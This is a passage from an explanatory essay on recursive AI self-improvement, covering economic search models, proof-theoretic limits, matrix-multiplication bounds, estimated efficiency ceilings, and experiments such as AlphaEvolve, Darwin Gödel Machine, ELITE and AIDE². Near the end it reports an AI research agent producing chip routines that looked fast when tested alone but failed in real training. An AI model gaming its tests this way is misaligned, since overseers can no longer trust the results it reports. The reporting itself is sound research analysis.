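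Kortum's theory predicts a constant flow of large improvements, while Jones's predicts a growing flow of small ones. Jones cites evidence that patents, breakthrough patents and academic papers have increased substantially, which favours his version. But it is hard to see how anyone could evaluate every recipe, or combination of ingredients. A laboratory that runs 1,000 trials a year can cover every combination of only about ten ingredients, and halving the cost of a trial adds just one more ingredient. With 266 ingredients, there are about as many recipes as atoms in the observable universe. According to the essay, growth in Jones's theory would slow if each evaluation used real resources. It continues only if researchers can discard nearly all the recipes without testing them.

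### The apple-picking model

These theories measure progress by the best technique found or the number of useful ideas. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, also keep track of which improvements remain and who can find them. They picture improvements as apples on a tree. Human researchers can reach every apple, but an AI agent can reach only the lowest, a share λ of the total. Each dollar of effort finds a fixed fraction of the unpicked apples within reach, at a rate r_H for humans and r_A for agents. After spending x_H on humans and x_A on agents, the share of apples left on the tree is

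λe^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H·x_H).

The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only humans can.

Suppose agents can reach only half of the apples but find those ten times as fast per dollar as people do, with r_A = 1 and r_H = 0.1 per million dollars. Spending $1 million on agents leaves 68% of the apples unfound, while spending it on people leaves 90%. But spending on agents alone can never bring that share below 50%, whereas spending $7 million on people does. The best plan is to spend the first $2.2 million on agents, until the next dollar would find as many apples if spent on people, and everything after that on people.

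The agent therefore produces a one-time jump. Once people resume work, each dollar removes the same percentage of the remaining possible improvements as before. A second run of the agent achieves much less than the first, so an agent that can match a week of one person's work can't match two weeks by running twice. Cunningham and Shetty roughly estimate that in March 2026, agents could improve an already well-tuned algorithm by as much as a week to a month of professional work would. Further progress with agents then needed a stronger model or a better scaffold.

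Making agents more efficient has a very different effect from making them more capable. If a more efficient design lets the laboratory run twice as many copies on the same chips, they find the easier improvements in half the time, but they still can't find the harder ones, which require more capable agents (a larger λ).

In the recursive version of the model, the apples are improvements to AI itself, and each generation of agents picks everything it can reach. Once the total harvest passes a minimum, each additional apple extends the next generation's reach by β. If f(λ) is the density of apples at the current height, a small increase in reach leads to a further increase βf(λ) times as large in the next generation. Without further human work, the process sustains itself only if βf(λ) exceeds 1. If βf(λ) is 1.25, an initial increase of four percentage points leads to another five, then 6.25.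 If it is 0.75, the same increase leads to three, then 2.25, and the later gains total only 12 points.

Agents can make a burst of progress when many improvements are at a similar level of difficulty, and the burst ends when they reach a level with fewer. Cunningham and colleagues also expect growth spurts because AI may improve only some of the algorithms involved in training. If two necessary processes each use half the compute and AI reduces one of them to almost none, overall efficiency only roughly doubles.

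The model is hard to apply mainly because an apple's height is defined only by how hard that improvement is for agents to find. Nobody can count the improvements just beyond agents' current ability until a stronger agent finds them. Cunningham and Shetty's evidence includes the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a network to GPT-2's level in the shortest time. Muon, a training method that people developed for the contest, cut the time by 21%, whereas two of the improvements that AI contributed saved about 1% each. These results indicate what agents could find in early 2026, but not how much more a slightly stronger agent would find. The answer probably also depends on the kind of work. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to do better at improving prompts and scaffolds, which take little compute to test, than at improving the initial training of large networks.

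### Guided search and local optima

The same contest shows why independent draws are a poor description of real research. Its participants set 77 records in about two years and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4. Independent draws would need about 10³³ trials to set that many records on average. The participants needed far fewer because they modified the current best design and had good ideas about which changes to try. Cunningham (2025) observes in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* that if search were undirected, a caveman would have been as likely as a software engineer to invent the transformer.

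Cunningham compares designs to places in a landscape that the searcher can't see, and distinguishes three kinds of landscape. In a random landscape, the quality of each design is an independent draw, so intelligence helps only in remembering what has already been tried. In a rugged landscape, neighbouring designs are similar in quality but distant ones are unrelated, so a simple rule for extrapolating from the nearest results is enough. In a regular landscape, hidden patterns connect distant designs, so a more intelligent searcher can learn much more from the same tests.

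A design that consists of 20 yes-or-no choices has about a million possible versions. If each choice affects quality independently of the others, 21 trials are enough to find the best version, one for the starting point and one for each change. If every change instead produces a new random quality, a version has a one in 21 chance of beating all 20 neighbours that differ from it by one choice, so there are about 50,000 local optima. A searcher that accepts only single changes that help will then almost certainly stop at one that is not the best. Chalmers was right that having more choices to change makes any one version less likely to be a local optimum, but in the random case the number of versions grows so much faster that the number of local optima still increases. Real designs lie somewhere between these extremes. Cunningham and Shetty conjecture that AI agents are good at reaching nearby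 local optima and worse at finding distant ones.

A searcher that can predict which designs are good can save many trials. Suppose an AI outlines a million designs and predicts the quality of each, with a correlation of 0.5 between predicted and true quality. If quality is normally distributed and the laboratory tests the 1,000 designs with the highest predictions, the best will be about 4.5 standard deviations above the average of the million. Blind search would need about 160,000 trials to do as well. If a network with 100 billion weights uses 10,000 tokens on each design, the million predictions take 2 × 10²¹ operations, less than 2% of the compute for one trial.

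Even perfect predictions would find a design only about 4.9 standard deviations above the average, because that is how good the best of the million is. To do better, the AI has to propose better designs. If its average proposal improves by one standard deviation, so does the best of 1,000. Blind search would need about 50,000 trials to match that. By comparison, halving the compute each trial uses added 0.2 standard deviations.

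In the model in *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Commercial Innovation* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2019), AI uses data on past successes and failures to draw a map of the possible combinations. The map's predictions will probably be least reliable for designs unlike any that the laboratory has tested. According to the essay on innovation, the same economists have argued, correctly, that with enough ingredients no AI could search all the combinations efficiently, but a good searcher doesn't need to search them all. The mathematician Henri Poincaré, whom the essay quotes, thought that useless combinations never enter an inventor's mind.

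### Discoveries that open new regions

A discovery can also make further discoveries easier. Kortum suggested extending his model so that successful research creates general knowledge, which improves the distribution of techniques still to be found. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) explain the Industrial Revolution in a similar way. In their model, people combine and modify existing goods by the same process for at least 200,000 years, and change is slow for a very long time before it suddenly takes off. In a small example from the speedrun, participants borrowed from computer vision a way of connecting layers that saved 8% at first, and later records built on it. Cunningham and Shetty left this effect out of their model, although they acknowledge that human discoveries allow agents to find more.

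If new regions open up fast enough, annual gains on a fixed stock of chips can grow. Suppose each trial always has a 1% chance of making the current design 2% more efficient, however good that design already is. In the first year, 1,000 trials bring about ten improvements, for a gain of 22%. If each trial then needs proportionally less compute, the laboratory can run about 1,220 in the second year and gain 27%, then about 1,550 in the third and gain 36%. If the chance of success instead halves each time efficiency doubles, the laboratory gains about 22% every year, because the extra trials only make up for the lower chance. If the chance falls faster than that, annual gains shrink. A searcher that gets better at choosing designs can slow this decline even where the easiest improvements are gone, but on a random landscape past trials don't help it choose.

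## Limits that hold for any design on a fixed computer

Some limits apply to every design a system's chips could run, however well the system searches. Some of these restrict what a system can prove about a rewrite before making it. Others restrict how fast any program can do a given task, or how capable a program can become. Limits on proof make self-improvement uncertain rather than impossible, but they are easy to mistake for limits on capability.

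### Proving that a rewrite will help

The laboratory's AI could refuse to change anything until it had proved that the change was worthwhile. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a system that works this way, and called it a Gödel machine after the logician Kurt Gödel. It runs in a loop:

1. Its designers write down axioms that describe the chips, the starting software, what they know of the environment, and a measure of success, such as the expected number of problems solved in the machine's remaining lifetime.
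2. Two programs share the chips. A solver works on ordinary problems, while a searcher derives theorems from the axioms.
3. The searcher looks for a theorem of one kind: that making a particular rewrite now leads to more expected success than carrying on as before.
4. When it finds a proof, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace any of the software, including the searcher.
5. The new version continues from there.

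"Carrying on as before" includes any better rewrite the machine might find later, so a proof also shows that waiting for something better isn't worthwhile. The machine therefore never makes a rewrite whose small gain would prevent a larger one. Schmidhuber concluded that every rewrite is the best choice available, given the axioms.

A Gödel machine's weakness is that it ignores any improvement it cannot prove. Suppose the laboratory's AI finds an architecture that halves training compute in small trials. Proving that it will do the same at full scale would require a mathematical theory of how well a given network learns from real text, which nobody has. A Gödel machine would pass over the architecture and keep using part of the chips to search, perhaps forever. The self-improving systems that people have built therefore test their changes instead.

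Rice's theorem, from 1953, seems to make checking a rewrite harder still. It concerns properties of what a program computes, such as playing perfect chess. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can determine for every program whether it has the property. For any program X, one can write a new program that first runs X and then plays perfect chess. The new program plays chess only if X eventually stops. A procedure that recognised every perfect chess player could therefore determine whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

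As Yampolskiy notes in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, this theorem applies to a search through all possible programs, because the search has to judge the intelligence of arbitrary code. An engineer only has to judge a few candidate programs, and can write them so that they are easy to check. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. On a fixed computer, every program eventually stops or returns to an earlier state, so in principle one can always find out what it does, but in practice this is hopeless because the number of possible states doubles with every bit of memory. But anyone can run a program to see whether it solves 900 of 1,000 set problems in an hour each.

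### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

Löb's theorem, from 1955, limits a system that will build a successor only after proving that everything the successor does will be good. Suppose both systems use the same axioms and rules, T, and the successor will take an action whenever it finds a proof in T that the action is good. The present system must then first prove that whatever T proves about actions is true. Löb showed that if T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" for some statement S, then T can already prove S itself. If T could prove that conditional for every statement, it could prove every statement, including false ones such as 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore can't prove that its own proofs are reliable in general, and can't approve a successor that relies on the same proofs.

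Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in a 2013 paper. One way around it is to give the successor weaker axioms, which the present system can prove reliable. But the successor must then give its own successor even weaker axioms. A system that starts with 100 levels of axioms can approve a chain of only 100 successors, each able to prove less than the last. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also described ways to avoid this weakening, each with drawbacks.

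The obstacle from Löb's theorem does not apply when a system can check its successor's behaviour directly. To approve a faster routine for multiplying matrices, for example, the system only needs to prove that the new routine gives the same answers as the old one. The obstacle also does not stop a laboratory that relies on evidence instead of proof. Mathematicians use the ordinary axioms of mathematics every day, even though they can't prove from those axioms that the axioms are consistent. Löb's theorem limits how certain a system can be about a chain of successors, not how capable they can be. That limit matters a great deal to anyone who wants a guarantee that the hundredth system will keep the first one's goals.

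Yampolskiy lists the procrastination paradox, in which a system can prove that a change would be good and also that its next version will be just as able to make the change tomorrow. Waiting seems to lose nothing, so the system waits, and the same reasoning applies the next day. With a fixed stock of chips, however, waiting wastes compute. If a new design halves the compute of a standard training run, every run on the old design wastes 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and a system that counts them has a reason to act today.

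The other puzzle is that a system cannot hold a complete model of itself and also record what the model does. The model would fill all of the system's memory, and any extra memory would become part of the system to be modelled. Yampolskiy adds that a system may lose the ability to analyse itself as it grows more complex and harder to understand. But redesign does not require a complete simulation. Engineers improve the code that defines a network's architecture and runs its training without knowing what each weight does, and an AI can do the same. That code may take up less than a megabyte, while 100 billion 16-bit weights fill 200 gigabytes.

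### Universal searchers and their constants

An AI that doesn't try to prove things about itself might instead look for the fastest possible method for each task. In 1973 Leonid Levin described a program that comes close to this for any problem whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a number. It runs every possible program at once, and gives each a share of the time that halves with every extra bit of the program's length. If a program of *l* bits solves the problem in *t* steps, Levin's search solves it in about 2^*l* × *t* steps. Since 2^*l* does not depend on the size of the problem, the search is optimal if constant factors are ignored.

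The constant factor makes it useless. A year of the laboratory's compute (1.3 × 10²⁶ operations) is enough to find a program that runs in 100 million operations only if the program is no longer than 60 bits, which is less than eight characters of text. For a program of 1,000 characters, the constant factor is about 10²⁴⁰⁸.

Marcus Hutter's "fastest and shortest algorithm", from 2002, goes further and covers any well-defined problem, even if solutions are hard to check. The user supplies one correct program, however slow. Hutter's algorithm then does three things side by side:

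- It goes through all possible proofs, looking for ones that show that another program always gives the same answers and stays within some time limit.
- It works out which of the programs found so far has the lowest time limit on the current input.
- It runs that program.

"The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems" describes an algorithm that, apart from some additive terms, takes at most five times as long as the fastest program whose correctness and speed anyone could prove. One of those terms covers the search for the proof and grows exponentially with the proof's length. A proof of 10,000 bits, about half a page of text, adds on the order of 10³⁰¹⁰ steps.

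These results are better evidence of where the gains from self-improvement must come from than of how far it could go, although they are often cited for the latter. Both programs are short and have existed for decades, and on the problems they cover, no self-improving system could beat them by more than constant factors and additive terms. All practical progress from the slowest program to the fastest is therefore in the constants that the theory ignores.

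A problem may have no fastest program. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that for any speedup chosen in advance, however large, there are problems for which every program can be improved by that much on all but a finite number of inputs. With a square-root speedup, a run of 10²⁴ steps shrinks to 10¹² with one faster program and to 10⁶ with the next, and the series of programs never ends. Hutter's algorithm avoids this limit by considering only programs that come with proofs.

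Blum's theorem concerns problems he constructed specially to have no fastest program, and there is no general method for finding the faster programs. Each faster program may also be slower on a longer list of small inputs, and a fixed computer can only read small inputs. Since there is always a fastest program for a finite set of inputs, the theorem removes a speed limit only for computers that can grow without end.

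### Whether a program can create information

A system that receives no outside input is also limited in what it can know. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, applies to programs as well as to datasets, where Goldblum and colleagues used it. If a program writes its successor without outside input, the program is itself a description of the successor, so the successor's complexity can't exceed the program's length by more than a small constant.

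Matthew Mahoney extended this to a series of self-improving programs. The first program and the number *n* fully describe the *n*th program, because anyone can reconstruct it by letting the first rewrite itself the right number of times. Writing down *n* takes about log₂ *n* bits, so after a million generations the complexity has risen by at most about 20 bits. Yampolskiy concludes that very little gain in knowledge is possible in practice.

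The proof is sound, but the laboratory's system is not sealed, because it trains on 10 trillion tokens of text. Even compressed to three bits per token, that text is 3 × 10¹³ bits, about 19 times what the network's weights can hold. Conversations with users and the results of other people's research add more information. Yampolskiy's longer 2015 paper leaves open whether recursive self-improvement can happen in isolation or needs contact with the outside world.

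Complexity is also a poor measure of skill. A string of random bits has the highest possible complexity and can't do anything. A very short program can play perfect chess by following every line of play to the end, but it would not finish its first move in the lifetime of the universe. DeepMind's AlphaZero started in 2017 with little more than the rules of chess, a network with random weights and a learning method. By playing against itself, it became strong enough to beat Stockfish, one of the best chess programs of the time. The training code and the random numbers it used already fully described the final network, so in Mahoney's sense AlphaZero learned almost nothing, even though it gained the ability to find good moves quickly.

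Mahoney's result limits self-improvement when the missing information exists only in the outside world. A sealed system cannot learn how a new drug affects the liver, however much it rewrites itself. The result does not limit speed or skill in games, mathematics or other problems that need no new observations.

Yampolskiy also sketches a proof by contradiction. Suppose a program cannot solve some problem, then rewrites itself and solves it. The rewriting was one of the program's own actions, so it could solve the problem all along. This is correct if "cannot" means never, even with unlimited time. But at constant compute, the kind of improvement that matters is solving problems faster, and the proof doesn't rule that out. If a program takes ten days per problem and spends 30 days redesigning itself to take an hour, it finishes a hundred problems in about 34 days, including the redesign, instead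 of 1,000.

Some tasks, such as noughts and crosses, have a highest possible level of performance. Yampolskiy adds checkers, which researchers have solved completely. He also argues that only more hardware can bring better solutions to problems for which every exact method takes too long on large cases. Such problems exist if the classes P and NP differ, which most computer scientists believe but nobody had proved as of late November 2026. His conclusion does not follow, because a problem that is hard in the worst case can still leave room for better methods on the cases that people meet. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of points, is a standard example of a hard problem. Yet in 2006 a team found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that none was shorter, without trying every route, which no computer could have done.

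### A proven floor: matrix multiplication

Neural networks spend most of their operations multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices in the usual way takes *n*³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Each entry can itself be a block of a larger matrix, so the saving repeats at every level and the total falls to about *n*^2.81. The smallest power that any method can approach is called the exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω. By 2024 the best known upper bound on ω had fallen to about 2.371. Many researchers expected ω to be 2, which is the lowest possible value because the answer has *n*² entries.

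In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that ω is at most 9/4. The proof showed that faster methods must exist but did not construct one. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's October results, the proof gives "no competitive finite matrix size". In *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026), Pass then constructed an explicit method with the same exponent.

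Pass's method starts with the task of multiplying one polynomial A (an expression such as 3 + 2z + z²) by many others, P₁, P₂ and so on. It multiplies A by *c* differences, P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and so on, then shifts each result one place further than the last and adds them all up. The middle terms cancel, leaving A × P₁ at one end of the sum and A × P₍c₊₁₎ at the other. Once A × P₁ is known, the separate results give the remaining products one by one. The *c* multiplications therefore produce *c* + 1 products, and the empty places in the middle of the sum have room for part of one more.

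The differences are slightly longer than the original polynomials, which uses up some of the saving, but repeating the trick in many variables compounds what is left. The method can then reach any exponent above

(3/2) × ln(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / ln(1 + 2/c).

With *c* = 10 this is 2.367, below the old record. With *c* = 100 it is 2.261, and it approaches 9/4 as *c* grows. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, proved the same bound for every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. They also showed that no combination of the proof's ingredients could give a bound below 9/4.

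That still left open whether a different approach might do better. On 24 November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that none can, so ω is exactly 9/4. Maier (2026) outlines the argument in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. A faster method would make it possible to repeatedly compress certain networks of small calculations that test whether all the words in a list are different. Repeated compression would shrink these networks below the minimum size set by a separate theorem, which is a contradiction. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had never expected proving a lower bound above 2 to be much easier than proving that P and NP differ, calls the result the bigger of two shocks in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026).

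The November proof also shows that, for every *n*, multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes at least *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, however many additions are used. Maier mentions an older lower bound of roughly 2.5*n*², due to Markus Bläser.

| Rows and columns | Usual method | Older floor | New floor | Usual method ÷ new floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁹ | 2.5 million | 2.8 million | 360 |
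| 10,000 | 10¹² | 250 million | 500 million | 2,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2.5 × 10¹² | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 63,000 |

For matrices of 10,000 rows, a size that large networks use, the new theorem only doubles the old lower bound. Below about 625 rows, the old bound is higher. The theorem settles what happens as matrices grow without limit, but at practical sizes it rules out very little that the old bound didn't already rule out.

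The upper bound changes little in practice either. Pass calls his algorithm "galactic" because the constants in its running time are enormous. A hypothetical method that takes 10¹² × *n*^(9/4) operations would need fewer operations than the usual method only when *n* exceeds 10¹⁶, and a matrix of that size has 10³² entries. Even Strassen's much simpler method has limited use. Applied once, it removes one multiplication in eight, for a speed-up of at most 14%, but it needs extra additions and data movement. AI chips have circuits that multiply small blocks in the usual way and add up the results, so exchanging multiplications for additions may save nothing. Such methods also tend to increase rounding errors, which are already large in the low-precision numbers that these chips use.

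The floor limits how fast a computer can multiply large square matrices exactly, but a better design may need fewer of those multiplications. A designer can use matrices that are mostly zeros, approximate the product, change the matrices' shape, or choose another architecture. Amanov and colleagues show that multiplying an *n* × √*n* matrix by a √*n* × *n* matrix takes little more than *n*² operations for large *n*, so the exponent is 2 for matrices this thin.

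A second result from the same day sets a closer limit on how fast a computer can perform the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. Since the 1960s, the standard method has taken about *N* log *N* steps for *N* measurements. Aaronson reports that OpenAI has proved the minimum to be about *N* times the square root of log *N* for methods that only scale and add numbers. For a million measurements, ignoring constants, the best such method would be only four or five times faster than the standard one.

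### Estimated ceilings

Nobody has proved such a floor for intelligence as a whole, so people estimate how much improvement is still possible. The most reliable estimates are for single parts of a system. For example, a kernel running at 50% of peak speed can get at most twice as fast. If the laboratory's whole training program ran at 50% of peak speed, tuning could cut its 17-day run to about eight and a half days at best. Further savings would have to come from a design that needs fewer operations, and peak speed doesn't limit how far the number of operations can be reduced.

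Scaling laws seem to set a more general ceiling. These are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that predict a network's error from its size and the amount of training data. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind published one known as the Chinchilla law:

error = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The last two terms shrink as the network and its data grow, but the 1.69 remains. It is the irreducible error, and reflects the fact that nobody can predict exactly which word a writer will choose next. For the laboratory's network, with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens, the predicted error is 1.86. This is the uncertainty of choosing among 6.4 equally likely tokens, while a perfect predictor would still face the equivalent of 5.4.

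The network may still be far below the highest possible level of skill, because much of its remaining error may lie in the few words that require real understanding, such as the last line of a proof. A system can also learn by solving problems and checking the answers, and the unpredictability of human prose does not limit this kind of learning. The 1.69 is an estimate, and in 2024 researchers who refitted the formula to data reconstructed from DeepMind's charts got 1.82.

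*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, estimates how much more efficient software could become, starting from a future AI that can do all AI research without people. The estimate is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, or between a million and ten million billion times, before software reaches its effective limits.

The first is the gap in training compute between that AI and a human. Forethought assumes that training the AI takes 10²⁸ operations and that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ in a lifetime of learning, so the AI needs 10,000 times as much compute, or four orders of magnitude more. To allow for uncertainty, Forethought widens the estimate to between two and six orders of magnitude.

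The second part is the gap between human learning and the best possible learning, for which Forethought multiplies seven guesses:

| Possible improvement on human learning | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Far more training data for a brain of that size | 10 | 100,000 |
| Only data relevant to the job | 3 | 10 |
| Better-quality data | 3 | 300 |
| No biological constraints, such as slow signals | 3 | 100 |
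| The best of the variation between people | 3 | 10 |
| A better basic learning algorithm | 3 | 30 |
| Direct exchange of information between copies | 3 | 10 |

The low figures multiply to about 7,000, or four orders of magnitude, and the high ones to about 9 × 10¹³, or 14 orders of magnitude. Forethought considered 14 extremely high and suspected that some gains appeared in more than one row, so it cut the upper end to 10. Adding the two parts gives a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

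The inputs to this calculation are uncertain. The estimates given earlier for the brain's compute over 30 years of life ranged from 3 × 10²⁰ to 10²⁵ operations. With 10²⁸ assumed for the AI, this range alone puts the first gap between 3 and 7.5 orders of magnitude. The 10²⁸ is also an assumption about a system that did not exist when Forethought wrote. If a training run like the laboratory's, of 6 × 10²⁴ operations, were enough to produce such an AI, the central estimate of the first gap would shrink from four orders of magnitude to less than one. A high ceiling in this calculation is therefore partly a result of assuming an AI that is inefficient to train and so has more room for improvement.

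The largest of the seven guesses applies the Chinchilla law, about 20 training tokens for each weight, to the brain. Forethought counts the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses as weights and assumes a person takes in one piece of data a second, or about 10⁹ in 30 years. By this measure the brain gets about two million times too little data. But DeepMind fitted the law to transformers reading text, and there is no strong reason to expect it to hold for nerve cells. Forethought concedes that the brain might follow a completely different law.

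The low column is less cautious than it looks. Every entry is at least 3, so the figures leave out the possibility that some improvements give no gain, even though a chip has constraints of its own and copies of an AI might gain little from exchanging raw data. If all seven low figures were 1, the lower end of the range would fall from six orders of magnitude to two.

An earlier version of the estimate shows that the result is sensitive to its assumptions. Six months before, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) used the same method in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* and estimated 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 13. They assumed a training run of 10²⁹ operations instead of 10²⁸, and 4 to 12 orders of magnitude beyond human learning instead of 4 to 10. They presented the figures as a rough research note. Because the two estimates share a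 method and an author, their overlap adds little support to either.

It is also unclear what the upper end would mean. Forethought interprets the gains as greater capability from the same training compute, equal to what today's methods would achieve with up to 10¹⁶ times as much. It does not expect the same AI to be trained with 10¹⁶ times less compute, which would take only 10¹² operations, or a four-hundredth of a second on one of the laboratory's chips. Forethought's interpretation assumes that capability keeps rising with effective compute far beyond any scale anyone has tested. According to the Chinchilla law, six more orders of magnitude of effective compute would cut the avoidable part of the error about eightfold, and 16 would cut it almost 300-fold. By then there would be practically nothing left to learn from predicting text, and further gains would have to come from other kinds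 of training.

Past gains are much smaller than these estimates. Forethought cites a hundredfold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training a network to GPT-2's level, and knows of no measured gain that is much larger. The 700-fold gain since 2019 is just under three orders of magnitude, so even the low estimate would require more than twice as many doublings. Forethought calls the distance to the limits a "massive remaining uncertainty". Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whom it cites as sceptics, doubt that a burst of software progress on fixed hardware would continue beyond one order of magnitude. They could be right even if the ceiling is 16 orders of magnitude away, because the laboratory may lack the compute for the experiments it needs long before it reaches that ceiling.

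## Experiments in which AI systems redesign AI systems

Since 2016, researchers have used AI systems to redesign nearly every part of an AI system, from the routines that run on the chips to the weights. Most of the experiments produced a better design, but far fewer tested whether the improved system was also better at finding the next improvement, which it must be for the gains to be recursive.

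### Low-level code

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses the company's Gemini language models to improve programs. It keeps a collection of programs, prompts the models to modify the promising ones, runs an automatic test on each new version, and adds the good ones to the collection. The user supplies the first program and the test.

One of AlphaEvolve's tasks was to find a better rule for cutting large matrix multiplications into blocks that fit in a chip's fast memory. Gemini's architecture and training method stayed the same, and the multiplications had to give the same answers. The new rule made the routine 23% faster on average than the engineers' version, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The routine must therefore have taken up only about 5% of training time. AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovered 0.7% of the compute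 in Google's data centres.

DeepMind did not report how much compute these searches used in total, but it did report that thousands of proposals from the language models were enough, whereas its earlier system FunSearch had needed millions. Even a search that used a lot of compute could save more than it used at this scale, since 1% of a 17-day training run is about 40,000 chip-hours for the laboratory with 10,000 chips.

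AlphaEvolve therefore helped to train its own successor, but cutting training time by 1% hardly makes the next Gemini better at writing routines. DeepMind called the gains moderate and estimated that an improvement takes months to reach the next version of AlphaEvolve.

### Scaffolds

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues presented in May 2025, is a coding agent that rewrites its own scaffold. It tests its rewrites instead of proving that they will help, as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would. Its language model stays frozen. The system keeps an archive of working versions, including mediocre ones, because a good version may descend from a poor one. Over 80 rounds, its score on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to fix, rose from 20% to 50%. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

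Zhang and colleagues assumed that an agent that is better at coding is also better at editing its own code. They tested this with a version in which the original agent made all the edits, and it reached only about 39%. The improved agents therefore seem to have been better at making improvements, although the comparison rests on very few runs because each is expensive. However, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's designers later found that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be, so their system chooses which agents to develop further by how well their descendants have done.

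Both systems spend most of their compute testing candidates on coding tasks. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, left those tests out. In each round of their system, ELITE, a frozen language model reads the agent's code, proposes seven changes and builds each one in a separate copy. It then reads the seven resulting programs and combines the compatible parts into a new version. The only checks are that the program runs and has the required connections to its tools. Ren and colleagues compared the three methods using the same starting agent and the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

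| Method | SWE-bench Pro, 60 tasks | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Tokens used by the search | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | | | |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 2.9 billion | 43 hours | $45 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 2.1 billion | 16 hours | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 80 million | 4.9 hours | $8 |

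The two older systems used the 60 tasks to guide their search, and hardly any of their gain carried over to the other two benchmarks. ELITE did nearly as well on the 60 tasks without using them in its search, and about a third of its gain carried over to SWE-bench Verified. With a different model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, all three systems gained less on the 60 tasks, but the older systems' gains carried over somewhat better.

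Most of ELITE's improvement came early. In a run that Ren and colleagues examined in detail, six of the first seven changes each raised the score by at least 17 points when applied alone, so the starting scaffold must have had some obvious faults. The other change passed all the checks but cut the score to 3.3%. The first combined version scored 81.7%, and the next four added only five points in total, with two setbacks. The scores give no evidence that the improved agents were better at making improvements. Ten rounds still raised the score from 71.7% to 83.3% when ELITE started from mini-swe-agent, an established scaffold, and used the much stronger Claude Opus 5.5.

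*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a two-loop system tested on tasks closer to AI research. In the inner loop, an agent tries to improve programs for machine learning, programming puzzles and agent scaffolds, with a fixed dollar budget for each task. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the first one's scaffold and keeps a rewrite only if the inner agent's solutions then score higher on hidden data. Both language models stay frozen. Over eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven, which raised the inner agent's score from 0.703 to 0.778. The company's own research agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749.

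The improved agent mainly made better use of its budget. The original put the full history of its attempts into its prompts, while the new one used a short summary, which made its prompts 7 to 50 times smaller by the end of a run. It also spread its attempts over five strategies instead of always refining the best solution so far. It matched or beat the company's agent on four benchmarks that were not used in the search. It also became less prone to a kind of cheating that nobody had selected against. On a separate set of tasks, 32% of its chip routines looked fast in isolation but crashed or lost most of their speed in real training, down from 55%.

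Chance alone could produce roughly seven accepted rewrites. If the starting agent and the 99 rewrites had all been independent random draws, an average of about four rewrites would have scored higher than everything before them. Srikanth and colleagues did three full runs, which accepted seven, four and two rewrites. The number of accepted rewrites is therefore no evidence that the outer agent was learning where to look for improvements. The results on the four other benchmarks are much better evidence that the inner agent improved.

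The same team also tested whether the improved agent was better at making improvements. They had the version from step 47 run the outer loop for 50 rounds, three times, and had the company's agent do the same from the same starting point. The average final grades were 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the company's. The improved agent approached its final grade after about 20 rounds, compared with about 40 for the company's agent, but Srikanth and colleagues considered three runs each too few to establish a difference and could not afford more.

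It is an open question how far a scaffold can improve a frozen model. Bobadilla-Suarez and Suh (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, hypothesise that new tools and new ways of dividing up a task let the same model find solutions it could not find before, up to a ceiling. When they ran 30 agents from one model family on 55 tasks, 23 of the tasks were each failed by a majority of the agents, and at least one was failed by all 30. Running more agents of a similar kind doesn't remove a weakness they share, but a different kind of scaffold might.

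### Architectures

In neural architecture search, a program proposes architectures, trains each one, and uses the scores to choose its next proposals. Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google popularised the method in 2016. Their program assembled networks for recognising small photographs from a fixed set of parts and trained 12,800 of them, using 800 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips most laboratories use for training) for about 28 days. The best network had an error rate of 3.65%, 0.09 percentage points lower than the best comparable human design.

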